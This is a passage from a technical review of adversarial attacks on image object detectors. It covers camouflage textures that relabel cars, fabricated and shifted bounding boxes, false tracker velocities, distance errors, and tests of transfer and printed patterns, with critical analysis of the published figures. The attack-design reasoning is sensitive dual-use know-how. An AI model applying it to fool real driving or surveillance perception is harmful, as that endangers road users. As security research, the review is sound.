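That is plausible, but their numbers are poor evidence for it. COCO has 80 classes, and false "person" boxes lower precision for only one of them. However many false people appeared, the mean could drop by at most about 1.25 points, even if precision for people fell from 100 to 0. Most of the 4-point drop must have come from damage to other classes, perhaps because the noise also disrupted the detection of nearby real objects.

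*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes how to hide or fabricate objects using the same loss, which is the objectness loss a detector would have if the picture contained no objects. To hide every object, the attacker changes the pixels to lower this loss, and to fabricate objects, the attacker changes them to raise it. The attacker doesn't choose the class or location of the false objects.

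With changes of at most 8 brightness levels, fabrication cut YOLOv3's mean average precision on PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 classes, from 83.4 to 0.25. The attack must have removed most of the real boxes or pushed them far down the ranking, because false boxes ranked below the real ones could not have caused this drop. The number of reported objects also rose sharply at every confidence threshold Chow and colleagues tried.

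Their separate success rate for fabrication is the share of images on which the detector reports more boxes than before. One extra box is enough, and it could be a duplicate on a real object. A stricter measure would be the number of boxes per image that overlap no real object, at a stated threshold.

### A car read as something else

A detector that calls a repainted car a person has mislabeled a real object, though the error may look like a false detection in a list of results. *Targeted Adversarial Camouflage Texture for Fooling Object Detectors via Native Supervision Redirection* (Di, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called TACT that produces this error. TACT covers a simulated car with a texture, sets the car's target label to "person", and adjusts the texture to reduce YOLOv3's ordinary training loss. It leaves the objectness and box-position terms of that loss unchanged,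 so the box stays on the car and only the label changes.

Across seven detectors, the "person" texture had an average success rate of 51.9%, the "traffic light" texture 50.1% and the "bird" texture 33.0%. These are percentages of the cars that the detector located correctly, so a texture can score well on a detector that misses most cars. Di and colleagues deliberately ignore any people or birds that the detector reports in the background, so their figures contain no false detections.

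Di and colleagues also printed textures for 1:24 scale models. At a viewing angle of 90 degrees, the "person" texture succeeded 88.6% of the time on Mask R-CNN. The "bird" texture succeeded only 4.8% of the time on YOLOv5, although in 48.0% of the photographs the detector either labelled the car "bird" or missed it, mostly the latter. Di and colleagues suggest that printing and photographing remove fine detail, which matters more for recognizing birds than people. In their simulations, the same strength of blur reduced the success rate of the "person" texture from 64%, and that of the "bird" texture from 57%, to below 10%. This supports the claim that fine detail matters, but not that it matters more for birds.

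### Adding a style loss

The losses for a stylised false detection already exist. An attacker could replace the adversarial loss in AdvCam's formula with TPatch's creating loss and place the mask over empty tarmac. But no published experiment seems to combine a style loss like AdvCam's with a false-detection loss and count the false objects. The attacks that use Gram matrices all start from a real object or a person. For example, the ring-shaped patches of Ji and colleagues change the label of a real traffic sign. *DisPatch* (2025), a defence paper, divides patch attacks into hiding and creating, and the natural-looking ones it describes are all hiding attacks.

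*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) comes closest to using style transfer to make a detector report absent objects. It describes posters that look like road surface and make a driving system report objects on an empty road. A discriminator network learns what real roads look like from drone photographs. A generator is then trained to make posters that the discriminator classifies as road and that cause the object detector to report objects. For each new scene, the attacker keeps the generator fixed and searches for the input that produces the most effective poster.

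This is a style objective in the everyday sense, but it uses a discriminator instead of the feature statistics of style transfer. The discriminator can also penalize an unnatural arrangement of cracks and stains, which a Gram matrix doesn't capture. The attack targets detectors that place boxes in three-dimensional space, so the results don't carry over directly to detectors that draw boxes on a picture.

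A natural style probably makes false detections harder to produce, because the pattern has to look like a car to the detector. A hiding attack can succeed with any pattern that doesn't, and rust or leaves already help with that. If the style loss allows only the colours and textures of oil stains, the attacker has to arrange the stains to form a car's features. The style loss permits this, but a content loss like TPatch's would restrict it.

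The attacker's choice of style should therefore matter more here than it does for hiding an object. A false traffic sign is easier to disguise as a logo than as stained tarmac. Texture can provide some of the evidence for a class. When Di and colleagues trained a texture with the correct label "car", YOLOv5 found 8.9 percentage points more of the simulated cars than it did with ordinary paint, although these objects already had the shape of a car.

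Chow and colleagues used faint noise to make a detector report objects where a person sees nothing unusual. Such noise rarely survives a camera, so a printed or painted pattern has to work through larger features, which people can also see. If the stains have to form something like wheels and a roofline before the detector reports a car, a passer-by may notice a car in them too.

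## Shifted bounding boxes

A shifted box has the right label but the wrong position or size, such as a "car" box that covers only the parked car's bonnet. No published stylised attack seems to be designed mainly to shift boxes. The evidence on shifted boxes comes from unstylised attacks, and for several of those, a box that disappears also counts as a success.

### How a detector places a box

Most detectors start from a reference box and predict corrections to it. In the region proposal stage of Faster R-CNN, the reference is an anchor, one of the fixed boxes at each grid position. The network outputs four offsets, two for the centre and two for the size:

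centre = anchor centre + *t* × anchor width

width = anchor width × e^*u*

The vertical position and the height work the same way. For an anchor 100 pixels wide, *t* = 0.3 moves the box 30 pixels to the right, and *u* = −0.2 narrows it to 82 pixels. The second stage repeats the calculation with the proposal in place of the anchor, which can correct a badly placed proposal.

Each DETR query outputs a box's centre, width and height directly, as fractions of the image size, without using anchors. YOLOv3 uses anchors and keeps each box's centre inside the grid cell that predicts it, which is 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide. To move the centre out of that cell, an attacker has to make a candidate from another cell outscore the original.

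### The regression loss in reverse

During training, a regression loss penalises offsets that differ from those that would fit the real object. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, give a common form, Smooth L1. For each candidate matched to a real object, it adds up a penalty for the error *z* in each of the four box parameters:

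penalty = ½*z*² if |*z*| < 1, and |*z*| − ½ otherwise

An error of 0.3 in the horizontal offset adds 0.045 to the loss. An attacker changes the image's pixels to raise the loss that the network's weights were trained to lower.

Raising the box loss gives the attacker little control, because the box may move left, move right or change shape. The loss is also almost flat around a perfectly placed box, where its slope equals *z*, so when an attacker adds it to a classification loss, it can have little influence early in the attack. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes an attacker who maximises that sum and may get either a wrong label or a wrong position. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) treats attacks on the two losses separately, which makes their effects easier to study.

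To choose the direction and keep the label, an attacker would need two terms:

adversarial loss = distance from the chosen wrong offsets − log(score for the right class)

TPatch's creating loss has the same structure. Without the score term, nothing stops the box from disappearing as it moves.

To shift a box far, the attacker must also suppress the well-placed candidates, as in a hiding attack, because NMS deletes only boxes that overlap a stronger box by more than a set threshold. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, for example, a displaced box with an IoU of 0.54 against the original can replace it, but one with an IoU of 0.4 leaves the original in place, and the detector reports both.

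### Shifts that AP50 does not register

The arithmetic for a box of 100 by 100 pixels shows how much movement AP50 tolerates:

| Change to the box | Shared area | Combined area | IoU | Result under AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved 30 pixels sideways | 7,000 | 13,000 | 0.54 | Correct |
| Moved 34 pixels sideways | 6,600 | 13,400 | 0.49 | One false detection and one missed object |
| Moved 18 pixels sideways and 18 down | 6,724 | 13,276 | 0.51 | Correct |
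| Shrunk to 71 by 71 around its centre | 5,041 | 10,000 | 0.50 | Correct |
| Height cut to 51 | 5,100 | 10,000 | 0.51 | Correct |

A sideways shift lowers AP50 only if it exceeds a third of the box's width, and it then has the same effect on the score as a missed car plus an unrelated false detection elsewhere in the picture. At an IoU threshold of 0.75, the limit is a seventh of the width, about 14 pixels here. An attack that lowers precision at 0.75 but not AP50 has therefore probably moved or resized boxes without removing them.

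### Attacks on proposals and final boxes

Li, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *TransRPN*, compare three losses for attacking region proposals with faint noise. One of them, which they call the shape loss, comes from their earlier work and targets the offsets directly:

shape loss = exp(−Σ (predicted offset − true offset)²)

The loss sums over the proposals that overlap a real object with an IoU above 0.5, and it falls from 1 towards 0 as they move away from the object. The confidence loss lowers the same proposals' scores, and the feature loss makes the network's internal features differ from those of the clean image. The final TransRPN attack uses only the feature loss.

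Li and colleagues generated the noise using a proposal network based on VGG-16 and tested it on 1,000 COCO images. The shape loss alone cut the AP50 of the Faster R-CNN based on the same network from 47% to 2%. On eight other detectors, AP50 fell to 22% to 36% with the shape loss, 31% to 43% with the confidence loss, and 2% to 16% with the feature loss. The shape loss, which disturbs the boxes, transferred better to all eight than the confidence loss, which lowers the boxes' scores.

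These results show that misplaced proposals can ruin detection, but not that the final boxes moved. If the second stage classifies a misplaced proposal as background, the detector misses the object, and AP50 falls whether the final box is misplaced or missing.

Combining the shape and confidence losses gave almost the same results as the confidence loss alone. The confidence loss probably dominates the search because it is a sum of logarithms with no lower limit, while the shape loss can fall by at most 1. An attacker who wants to move boxes would have to weight the two losses carefully.

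Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, attack both stages of Faster R-CNN with patterns for clothing and masks. Their proposal loss pushes scores towards "background" and adds, for each proposal,

confidence × distance from a chosen distorted box

The multiplication gives the most confident proposals the most weight. It also lets the attack lower the loss by reducing a proposal's confidence instead of moving its box. That suits Huang and colleagues, who want to hide people or change their labels, but it would suit an attacker who wants to preserve the label poorly. They attack only the proposals in the first rounds of the search, then add losses on the final labels and boxes.

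NumbOD, an attack from December 2024, also shifts and compresses predicted boxes.

The attacks constrain appearance differently. TransRPN changes each pixel by at most 15 of the 255 brightness levels and doesn't require the image to resemble anything else. Huang and colleagues keep every pixel of their pattern within a fixed distance of the matching pixel in a chosen natural image and add a smoothness loss. Their patterns can pass for printed clothing, but because the limit applies to each pixel separately, it is closer to AdvART's comparison with an artwork than to a style loss.

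### Measured shifts

The most direct measurements come from Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021), in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, which introduces an attack called LDAP. It uses up to ten small rectangular patches and searches for their positions, sizes and pixel values together. To move boxes sideways, it minimises

Σ IoU with the target's box × horizontal offset

over the candidates that the detector could report as the target. As in CNCA's loss, the IoU factor favours well-placed candidates. Two further terms penalise the patches' total area and the size of the change to the pixels. The second of these is called a texture loss, but it keeps the patch close to the original pixels and doesn't compare feature statistics, so LDAP is not a stylised attack.

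LDAP counts a shift as successful if no box with the right label has an IoU of 0.5 or more with the target. The table gives the average patch area needed to hide or shift an object, as a percentage of the object's area. The examples of people come from COCO, and those of cars from D²-City, a set of dashcam videos.

| Detector | Hide a person | Shift a person's box | Hide a car | Shift a car's box |
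|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 9.4 | 13.9 | 4.7 | 8.0 |
| Mask R-CNN | 9.7 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| SSD | 6.4 | 8.8 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| YOLOv3 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 11.7 |

Shifting a bounding box took about 1.4 to 1.5 times as much patch area as hiding the object for people, and 1.7 to 4 times as much for cars. Every successful hiding attack would also pass the test for a shift, so an attacker who only wanted to pass that test could use the smaller hiding patches. Optimising the horizontal offset seems to be a harder way to spoil a detection than lowering its score.

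The two tests overlap here too, so it is impossible to know how many boxes actually moved. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks met the criterion by making the box vanish. Some successful examples also shrink the box or move only one edge.

The phrase "shifting a car to the wrong lane" overstates what the test on cars measures. A car is about 1.8 metres wide, so a sideways shift of a third of its width is 60 centimetres, while traffic lanes are often more than 3 metres wide. The criterion shows that the box no longer fits the car, but doesn't show which lane the car appears to be in. All of these tests used altered image files, not printed patches.

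In Zhu and colleagues' results, with the same loss, two patches side by side needed more area on average than two stacked vertically, on all four detectors and for both people and cars. These averages don't support their suggestion that side-by-side patches have an advantage when the aim is a horizontal shift.

### Metrics that separate position from label

Winter and colleagues designed their benchmark to separate localisation errors from classification errors. They tested seven COCO-trained detectors on PASCAL VOC 2007, using attacks that add noise to the whole image. Besides mean average precision, they report two measures, both at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

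The first, APloc, is average precision with all classes merged into one, so a well-placed box around a car counts as correct even if its label is "boat". The classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of real objects for which the most confident box, among those that overlap the object sufficiently, has the right label.

The table gives the relative drop in each measure for YOLOv3.

| Attack | Intended error | Drop in APloc (%) | Drop in CSR (%) |
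|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD | Wrong class | 19.5 | 51.0 |
| CAA | Wrong class | 52.1 | 67.8 |
| OSFD | Any error | 93.5 | 70.2 |
| PhantomSponges | False detections | 10.1 | 11.4 |

For EBAD, the measures show that most boxes stayed close enough to their objects but many had the wrong label, which mean average precision alone would not reveal. For OSFD, they imply that YOLOv3 still found and correctly labelled about a quarter of the objects, but APloc fell to about 5%, so many false boxes must have ranked above the correct ones.

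Neither CSR nor APloc separates shifted boxes from other errors. If an attack moves the boxes of 40 out of 100 cars by 34 pixels, CSR falls to 60%, as it would if those 40 boxes vanished. This is because CSR's denominator includes every real object, found or not, although Winter and colleagues describe CSR as independent of localisation failures. The shifted boxes also lower APloc because they count as false detections, but unrelated false boxes with the same scores would lower it equally. The published values also appear to contain a copying error, since FCOS and Mask R-CNN have identical figures for both measures under every attack.

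A better measure already exists for ShiftAttack, an attack that Winter and colleagues describe but did not test. ShiftAttack raises the confidence of badly placed candidate boxes so that they replace the well-placed ones during post-processing. Its success rate counts an object only if no correct box matches it but a box with the same label still overlaps it by a required amount, which excludes missed cars. The localisation errors that Bolya and colleagues define serve much the same purpose and would work for any attack. Measuring shifts that still count as correct under AP50 would also require the distance between the boxes before and after the attack.

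### Whether a style can move a box

A style loss based on the Gram matrix does not depend on where features are, so it neither helps nor prevents a shift. Style alone does not seem to move boxes much, since Cao and Johnson found that boxes fitted repainted objects slightly better than they fitted the originals. The shift would have to come from the adversarial loss.

Cai and colleagues come closest to testing this with their desert and jungle textures, because their adversarial loss gives a small weight to box position. But they do not report how far the remaining boxes moved.

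This account of how an attack could work is inference. An adversarial loss could arrange the permitted texture into false edges. For example, a long straight border between rust and clean paint might look like the end of the car, especially if the rust beyond it resembles the road. The style loss would allow this border if the overall amounts of rust and paint still matched the reference. The smoothness loss would not prevent it, because a long border adds less to that loss than mild speckle does. A border 200 pixels long with a step of 50 brightness levels adds about 10,000, while speckle averaging 5 levels per pixel over a 200-by-200 area adds 200,000.

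Some evidence suggests that edges matter. *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours* (2023) changes pixels along the outlines of people and their body parts, covering at most 5% of each person's area. In one experiment, it tries to move the boxes of 1,000 people in COCO images and measures complete IoU, which is ordinary IoU minus penalties for a displaced centre and a distorted shape.

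On Faster R-CNN, the average fell from 0.87 on clean images to 0.70 with a central square patch and 0.10 with changes along the outlines. On DETR, it fell from 0.94 to 0.89 with the square and 0.30 with the outlines. The outlines were more effective partly because they spread the changes out. A thin 2-by-2 grid with the same area as the square also lowered the average more than the square did, to 0.27 on Faster R-CNN, but the outlines lowered it further than the grid on seven of the nine detectors. The experiment counts a vanished box as zero, so an average of 0.10 could mostly reflect undetected people rather than shifted boxes. The changed pixels could also take any colour, whereas a style such as rust or foliage would restrict them.

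If false edges do work, moving a box takes changes at both ends of the car. Suppose the attacker hides the rear third of a car from the detector. The box then covers the front two thirds and has an IoU of 0.67, which still counts as correct. If the attacker instead paints a strip of road so that the box extends past the bonnet by a third of the car's length, the IoU is 1/(1 + ⅓) = 0.75. Doing both moves the whole box by a third and lowers the IoU to 0.5. Besides making part of the car look like road, the attacker then has to make part of the road look like a car, which has the same difficulties as creating a stylised false detection.

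A content loss makes it harder to shift a bounding box, because it penalises adding new edges and removing old ones. Fang and colleagues' structure loss would do the same. An attacker could leave these terms out when restyling bare tarmac, but the restyled strip of road stays behind when the car drives off.

### Tracking and distance

Small shifts matter most to systems that use a box's exact position. A tracker links boxes from one frame to the next, often by their overlap, and estimates each object's speed from its movement. A shifted box that still overlaps the real car well is well suited to misleading the tracker, because the tracker matches it to the same car.

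*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) describes an attack in which a patch on the back of a car erases the car's bounding box and creates one of similar shape slightly to one side. The tracker attaches the new box to the existing track and estimates a false velocity. A parked car may then seem to cut in front of the vehicle behind, or a car directly ahead may seem to move out of the way.

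The false speeds can be large. If a car 4.5 metres long appears 100 pixels wide from the side, shifting its box by 10 pixels per frame for three frames moves its apparent position by 1.35 metres. At 30 frames per second, that is about 49 km/h. The last box still has an IoU of 0.54 with the car's true box, so AP50 counts all three boxes as correct. Real trackers smooth their estimates, which would reduce the false speed.

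Attackers can also target the identities that trackers assign. *PapMOT* (2025) trains a patch to make the tracker assign the wrong identity. The patch produces a box that is similar in size to the target's and has a high IoU with it, while lowering the confidence of the original box. *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* (2021) describes an attack on single-object trackers that gradually lowers the overlap between the clean and altered boxes until the tracker drifts away from the object. This attack has to alter every frame.

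A patch that suddenly appears is better suited to creating a false speed than permanent paint is. If a rusty door shifts the box by the same 20 pixels in every frame, the tracker gets the position wrong but infers no movement. The shift would have to change with distance or viewing angle to create a false speed, and no stylised attack has been shown to do this.

A constant error can still spoil an estimate of distance. A system with one camera may calculate

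distance = focal length × real height / height in pixels

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 metres high and 100 pixels tall in the image is 15 metres away. If the box shrinks to 71% of its height and width, the estimated distance rises to 21 metres. If only the height shrinks, to 51 pixels, the estimate rises to 29 metres, almost twice the true distance. Both boxes count as correct under AP50. Systems that measure depth with radar, lidar or a second camera depend less on the box's height, but may still use the box's position to decide which measurements belong to the car.

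## Natural appearance, unseen detectors and real scenes

Most of the results so far come from altered image files, tested on the same detector used to build the attack. On a real street, people also see the repainted car, the attacker may not know which detector is in use, and someone has to reproduce the pixel colors in paint.

### The price of a natural look

Duan and colleagues raised λ, the weight that trades camouflage for attack strength, only until each attack succeeded, so their example pictures show AdvCam at its most natural. In their separate test on 2,000 photographs, enlarging the altered region from 40 to 120 pixels across, a ninefold increase in area, helped the attack more than raising λ tenfold, so an attacker who can spread rust over more of the car has less need to distort it.

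Wei and colleagues tried five weights from 0 to 20 on two ACAP patches. Higher weights hid people better but lowered two standard image-quality scores. The team chose 10 as the default.

The vehicle textures of Cai and colleagues show both ends of the trade-off most clearly, because the team also trained versions without one of the two losses. The table gives precision at an IoU of 0.5, in percent. Lower values mean a stronger attack, but this measure ignores cars that the detector misses completely.

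| Texture | YOLOv5 | YOLOv9 | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 75.4 | 82.4 | 86.5 |
| No adversarial loss | 54.6 | 65.6 | 60.6 |
| Both losses (desert) | 47.6 | 55.2 | 58.7 |
| No style loss | 35.9 | 42.0 | 32.1 |

With the style loss in place, adding the adversarial loss lowers precision by only another 2 to 10 points, so most of the finished camouflage's effect remains without it. Cai and colleagues don't say which style they used for the reduced versions, but the full jungle and desert textures score within about a point of each other. They trained against YOLOv3, which isn't one of the three detectors compared here, so the adversarial loss may well contribute more on that model.

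Automatic scores are a poor guide to how natural the camouflage looks. Cai and colleagues compare each rendered car with the original scene using LPIPS, which measures how much two images differ in their neural network features, so a lower score means the images are more similar. In the desert, their texture scores 0.089, a car covered in random noise 0.093 and a car in ordinary paint 0.128, but a passer-by would be unlikely to find random noise less conspicuous than ordinary paint. The texture trained without a style loss scores 0.082, the same as the full jungle texture.

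Wei and colleagues found a similar mismatch between automatic and human ratings. A quality model scored ACAP at 47.0 out of 100 and DPatch, an unstylised patch that looks like noise, at 43.4. People rated them 6.7 and 2.1 out of 10 for aesthetics.

### Natural patches with a changing subject

In *Diff-NAT*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2026) argue that the imbalance between appearance and attack strength affects natural-looking patches in general. Some methods fix an art style, others stay close to one chosen picture, and others search an image generator for pictures of a single class, such as dogs. Each restriction reduces the number of patterns available and often excludes the strongest ones.

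Their example of a fixed style is LAP, a cartoon-like patch that left YOLOv2 with an average precision of 63.8% for people in their tests, compared with 9.7% for the best earlier natural-looking patch. The size of that gap is uncertain, since Wei and colleagues quote 43.1% for LAP on the same detector. The main results also leave out patches with an unrestricted look, so they rank natural patches against one another but don't show how much looking natural weakens the attack.

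Diff-NAT loosens the restriction. It starts from the prompt "A high quality image of a dog" and alternates between two searches. One changes the numbers that represent the word "dog", which lets the picture drift towards other subjects. The other changes the noise from which the diffusion model makes the picture, which alters details within a subject. Against YOLOv3, average precision was 56.5% after searching over the noise alone, 33.0% after searching over the word alone, and 22.9% after combining the two.

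The attack's strength depends heavily on the patch's subject. With fixed prompts and larger patches, average precision was 24.2% for a dog, 25.4% for an astronaut on a horse, 53.9% for a cat and 60.1% for a field of sunflowers. Diff-NAT gains strength by letting the attack determine the subject, which suits a T-shirt because almost any picture is acceptable there. But someone who needs a car to look rusty can't let the rust turn into something else, so the imbalance remains for that kind of camouflage.

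### What the human studies asked

The studies of appearance put quite different questions to people.

| Attack | Question | Answers in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| AdvCam | Is this picture natural and realistic? | 80.7%, against 77.3% for faint noise and 19.0% for a conspicuous patch |
| ACAP | Which of these patches would you prefer on your T-shirt? | 43.6%, against 25.1% for the runner-up |
| Fang and colleagues, first study | Which of three edits best matches the reference area? | 53.1% at the image level, 85.3% at the scene level |
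| Fang and colleagues, second study | Which of three edits looks most natural in the scene? | 71.4% on LINZ, 94.6% on COCO |
| Diff-NAT | Which four patches look most natural? | 75.6% for its best patch, 27% to 38% for the other five |

AdvCam's question comes closest to what an attacker needs to know, because the 130 participants saw each picture on its own. Its lead over faint noise could be due to chance, since each percentage has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. More seriously, Duan and colleagues report no score for untouched photographs. AdvCam's 80.7% would be a noticeable drop if people call 95% of ordinary photographs natural, but almost no drop if they call 82% natural. The study also left out failed attacks. It took each style from another picture of the same class, and making one mailbox look like another is an easier case than making a clean car look rusty.

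ACAP's question to its 52 participants was about taste. They chose among five patches, so the average share would be 20%, and ACAP did clearly better than that. But a person may happily wear a patch that a security guard would find odd.

In the first study by Fang and colleagues, participants saw the original photograph and the reference area next to the edits, so they knew the vehicle had been altered, and even the best-matching edit could still look wrong. The method's lead was also uneven, and it roughly tied with Diff-PGD for image-level edits of aerial photographs. The second study compared the full method only with weakened versions of itself, such as one without the style loss. They chose this design because earlier attacks also damage the vehicle's shape, which would affect people's answers. The second study is good evidence that the extra losses improve the picture, but it doesn't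 show that the result would pass for an ordinary car.

Yan and colleagues asked 45 people to cast four votes each among 16 patches, so the average patch received votes from 25% of them. Five of the team's own six patches scored only somewhat above that average.

None of these studies tested whether people could spot an altered object in a live scene. The three-second comparison by Xu and colleagues, described earlier, came closer, but its participants were told to compare two pictures side by side. Cai and colleagues describe a dataset called PAN that combines human ratings of naturalness with eye tracking of 126 volunteers. The eye tracking could show whether an object draws people's gaze, which matters more to an attacker than whether they like it. A direct test would be to give people an unrelated task in a street with a repainted car, then ask whether they noticed anything unusual.

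### Detectors the attacker did not use

ACAP loses most of its effect on detectors other than YOLOv2 and YOLOv3-tiny, and leaves Faster R-CNN with an average precision of 88.3%.

Fang and colleagues' whole-vehicle edits transfer much better. The table gives AP50 in percent, averaged over image-level and scene-level styles. Italics mark the detector used to build the attack.

| Photographs | Attack built on | Faster R-CNN | ViTDet | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 |
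|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | No attack | 85.6 | 91.4 | 88.3 | 90.7 |
| COCO | Faster R-CNN | *15.8* | 40.0 | 30.2 | 39.0 |
| COCO | ViTDet | 38.5 | *15.9* | 34.4 | 39.6 |
| LINZ | No attack | 98.3 | 97.8 | 97.4 | 95.4 |
| LINZ | Faster R-CNN | *22.9* | 33.7 | 32.3 | 19.3 |
| LINZ | ViTDet | 11.4 | *12.4* | 38.6 | 25.2 |

On COCO, unseen detectors keep about twice as much AP50 as the detector attacked directly, but they still lose at least 47 points. Repainting alone causes part of that loss, lowering Faster R-CNN to about 66 AP50 and ViTDet to about 73. The second, adversarial stage of training therefore accounts for another 28 to 33 points on detectors not used in that training.

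Surprisingly, the attack built on ViTDet lowers Faster R-CNN's AP50 on LINZ to 11.4, while the attack built on Faster R-CNN itself lowers it only to 22.9. A pattern that exploited only weaknesses specific to ViTDet could not do this. The two attacks used the same loss weights, so the most likely explanation is that training against ViTDet produced repaints that make cars harder to recognise in general.

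Fang and colleagues also asked multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures, whether each image contained a vehicle. Accuracy fell from 87.5% to about 32% on COCO and from 96.3% to about 11% on LINZ. This is strong evidence that the attack transfers, since these models work quite differently from detectors. It doesn't show how easily a person would find the vehicle, and neither of their human studies measured that.

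### Transfer to transformers

Winter and colleagues conclude, less favourably for attackers, that current attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors. Their results support only a narrower claim. The table gives the relative drop in mean average precision, in percent, for two noise attacks: EBAD, which tries to cause wrong labels, and OSFD, which tries to cause any error. DINO is a recent detector built entirely from transformers and is unrelated to the DINOv3 vision model.

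| Detector | Feature extractor | EBAD, built on YOLOv3 | OSFD, built on YOLOv3 | OSFD, built on Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | Convolutional | 53.9 | 89.5 | 89.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | Transformer (Swin-T) | 17.1 | 85.5 | 99.4 (white-box) |
| YOLOX | Convolutional | 12.1 | 84.3 | 76.1 |
| DINO | Transformer (Swin-L) | 4.5 | 27.3 | 40.2 |

Only DINO withstands OSFD. DETR, which uses a transformer to produce its boxes, loses about 90% of its precision, and Mask R-CNN with a transformer as its feature extractor loses almost as much. The convolutional YOLOX withstands EBAD better than Mask R-CNN does, so DINO's size and training may matter as much as its architecture. The attack that hurt DINO most was generated using Mask R-CNN with a smaller feature extractor from the same family as DINO's, so similarity between the two detectors probably also helps an attack transfer.

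The type of attack explains much of the contrast with Fang and colleagues. Winter and colleagues tested only noise over the whole image, which in OSFD's case changes each pixel by at most about 7 brightness levels. Resizing can weaken such noise. Another attack they describe cut DETR's mean average precision to 13.2% at the processed image size, but only to 66.6% once they scaled the images back to their original size. A repaint changes the colour of whole panels, which survives resizing and affects features that most detectors are likely to use.

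The target detectors also differ. Fang and colleagues tested ViTDet but not DINO, the most resistant detector in the benchmark. Their results show that a transformer feature extractor is not enough to stop a stylised attack. However, ViTDet keeps the region proposals and output stages of the Faster R-CNN family, so moving an attack from Faster R-CNN to ViTDet is a smaller step than moving it to DINO.

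Cai and colleagues tested a stylised desert texture on DETR, which then missed 58.4% of the cars it had previously found, the second-highest rate among their five detectors. But DETR also missed 42.3% of cars covered in random noise. Across all five detectors, the miss rate averaged 45.5% with the desert texture and 29.7% with random noise, a difference of about 16 points. On Faster R-CNN, random noise caused slightly more misses than the desert texture, 26.8% against 24.5%.

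Diff-NAT's patches transfer unevenly. A patch built on YOLOv2 left that detector with an average precision of 4.4%, YOLOv3-tiny with 20.3% and YOLOv3 with 51.0%. Another, built on Faster R-CNN, left YOLOv3-tiny with a lower average precision (24.1%) than Faster R-CNN itself (32.0%). These figures are far lower than ACAP's on unseen detectors. But Yan and colleagues report no result for an ordinary picture of the same size, so some of the effect may come from covering part of the person.

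### A style attack designed for transfer

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, make transfer between networks part of the search for an attack. They start from the premise that many attacks depend on an exact combination of pixel values that happens to fool one network but fails on another with slightly different decision boundaries. They therefore look for attacks that still work when the picture changes a little.

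Each step of STAR first searches for the small disturbance that would most weaken the attack, then updates the picture so that the attack succeeds despite it. The rest of the objective resembles AdvCam's, with content, Gram-matrix style and smoothness losses, plus an edge loss that preserves outlines.

STAR attacks image classifiers. When built on a ResNet-50, it fooled five other classifiers 84% to 100% of the time on ImageNet photographs. It averaged 94%, compared with 66% for an earlier style attack. On the smaller photographs of CIFAR-100, attacks built on each of three convolutional networks had the least success against a vision transformer, but STAR still fooled it 76% to 83% of the time.

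It is harder to tell how much the search for transfer contributes. When Luo and colleagues removed the adversarial loss, the success rate fell from 99% to 71% according to their text, but to 85% according to their table. If they removed the whole loss, style transfer alone fooled the classifiers most of the time. They did not test detectors or printed pictures. The two-part search could in principle use a detector's loss instead of a classifier's, but a hiding attack would then have to keep every candidate box on the car suppressed under the disturbance.

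### Printed patterns and model cars

Physical tests are small and hard to compare. Winter and colleagues left physical attacks out of their benchmark because nobody can standardise printing, lighting and camera angles in a digital test.

Wei and colleagues printed three ACAP patches on white T-shirts and used a laptop to film two people, one wearing a patch and the other wearing the cartoon it was made from. In the three scenes, which were both indoor and outdoor, YOLOv2 found the person in the cartoon shirt and missed the one wearing the patch. The cartoon shirt is a good control because both people stood in the same light in front of the same camera. But Wei and colleagues give no success rate, distances or angles, and they tested only the detector used to build the patches. Yan and colleagues show photographs of people with 40-centimetre Diff-NAT patches, also without a success rate.

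Cai and colleagues covered 1:24 scale models of an Audi Q5 with printed textures. The table shows YOLOv5's precision (%) at an IoU of 0.5 in their simulation and on photographs of the models.

| Texture | Simulation | Printed models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 75.4 | 87.5 |
| Random noise | 62.5 | 78.9 |
| FCA | 27.4 | 77.8 |
| ACTIVE (reconstructed) | 62.1 | 49.3 |
| Desert style | 47.6 | 26.3 |
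| Jungle style | 47.8 | 27.3 |

The stylised textures did best on the model cars, but the change in ranking is suspicious. Printing normally weakens an attack, as it did for FCA, which went from the strongest texture to almost no effect, but the two stylised textures became much stronger. Perhaps their colours survived printing better. The photographs may also have differed in ways that favoured them, since Cai and colleagues say they could not control the conditions as precisely as in the simulation. They don't give the number of photographs, so it is impossible to tell how much of this is chance. A model car also has none of the dirt and few of the reflections of a full-sized one.

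### Projected camouflage

Fang and colleagues projected their altered images onto physical models instead of printing them. For the aerial photographs, they fixed an 18-centimetre 3D-printed car to a whiteboard and projected the rest of the scene around it. For COCO, they estimated depth from single photographs and 3D-printed the scenes. They photographed each scene, repainted the vehicle in the photograph, projected the result back onto the model and photographed it again. Projecting the original picture barely changed Faster R-CNN's confidence, so projection alone did not hide the vehicles.

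The attack succeeded on all 15 images, but the criterion for success was generous. A vehicle counted as detected only if its confidence passed 0.948 in the aerial scenes or 0.806 in the COCO scenes. These thresholds gave the best balance of precision and recall on validation images. The repainted vehicles scored below 0.22 and 0.55 in the two aerial tests and below 0.71 in one COCO test. In the other COCO test, the detector missed them completely. With a threshold of 0.5, some might have counted as detected. Even by this criterion, 15 successes in 15 attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 82%. Fang and colleagues sensibly decline to report AP50 for so few images.

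The set-up also avoided most of the difficulties of attacking a detector on a street. The room was nearly dark, the plastic was matt, and the phone stood close to the projector's line of sight. The attack was built from a photograph taken from that position, whereas a real car has to stay hidden from cameras whose positions the attacker doesn't know.

### One photograph and a whole car

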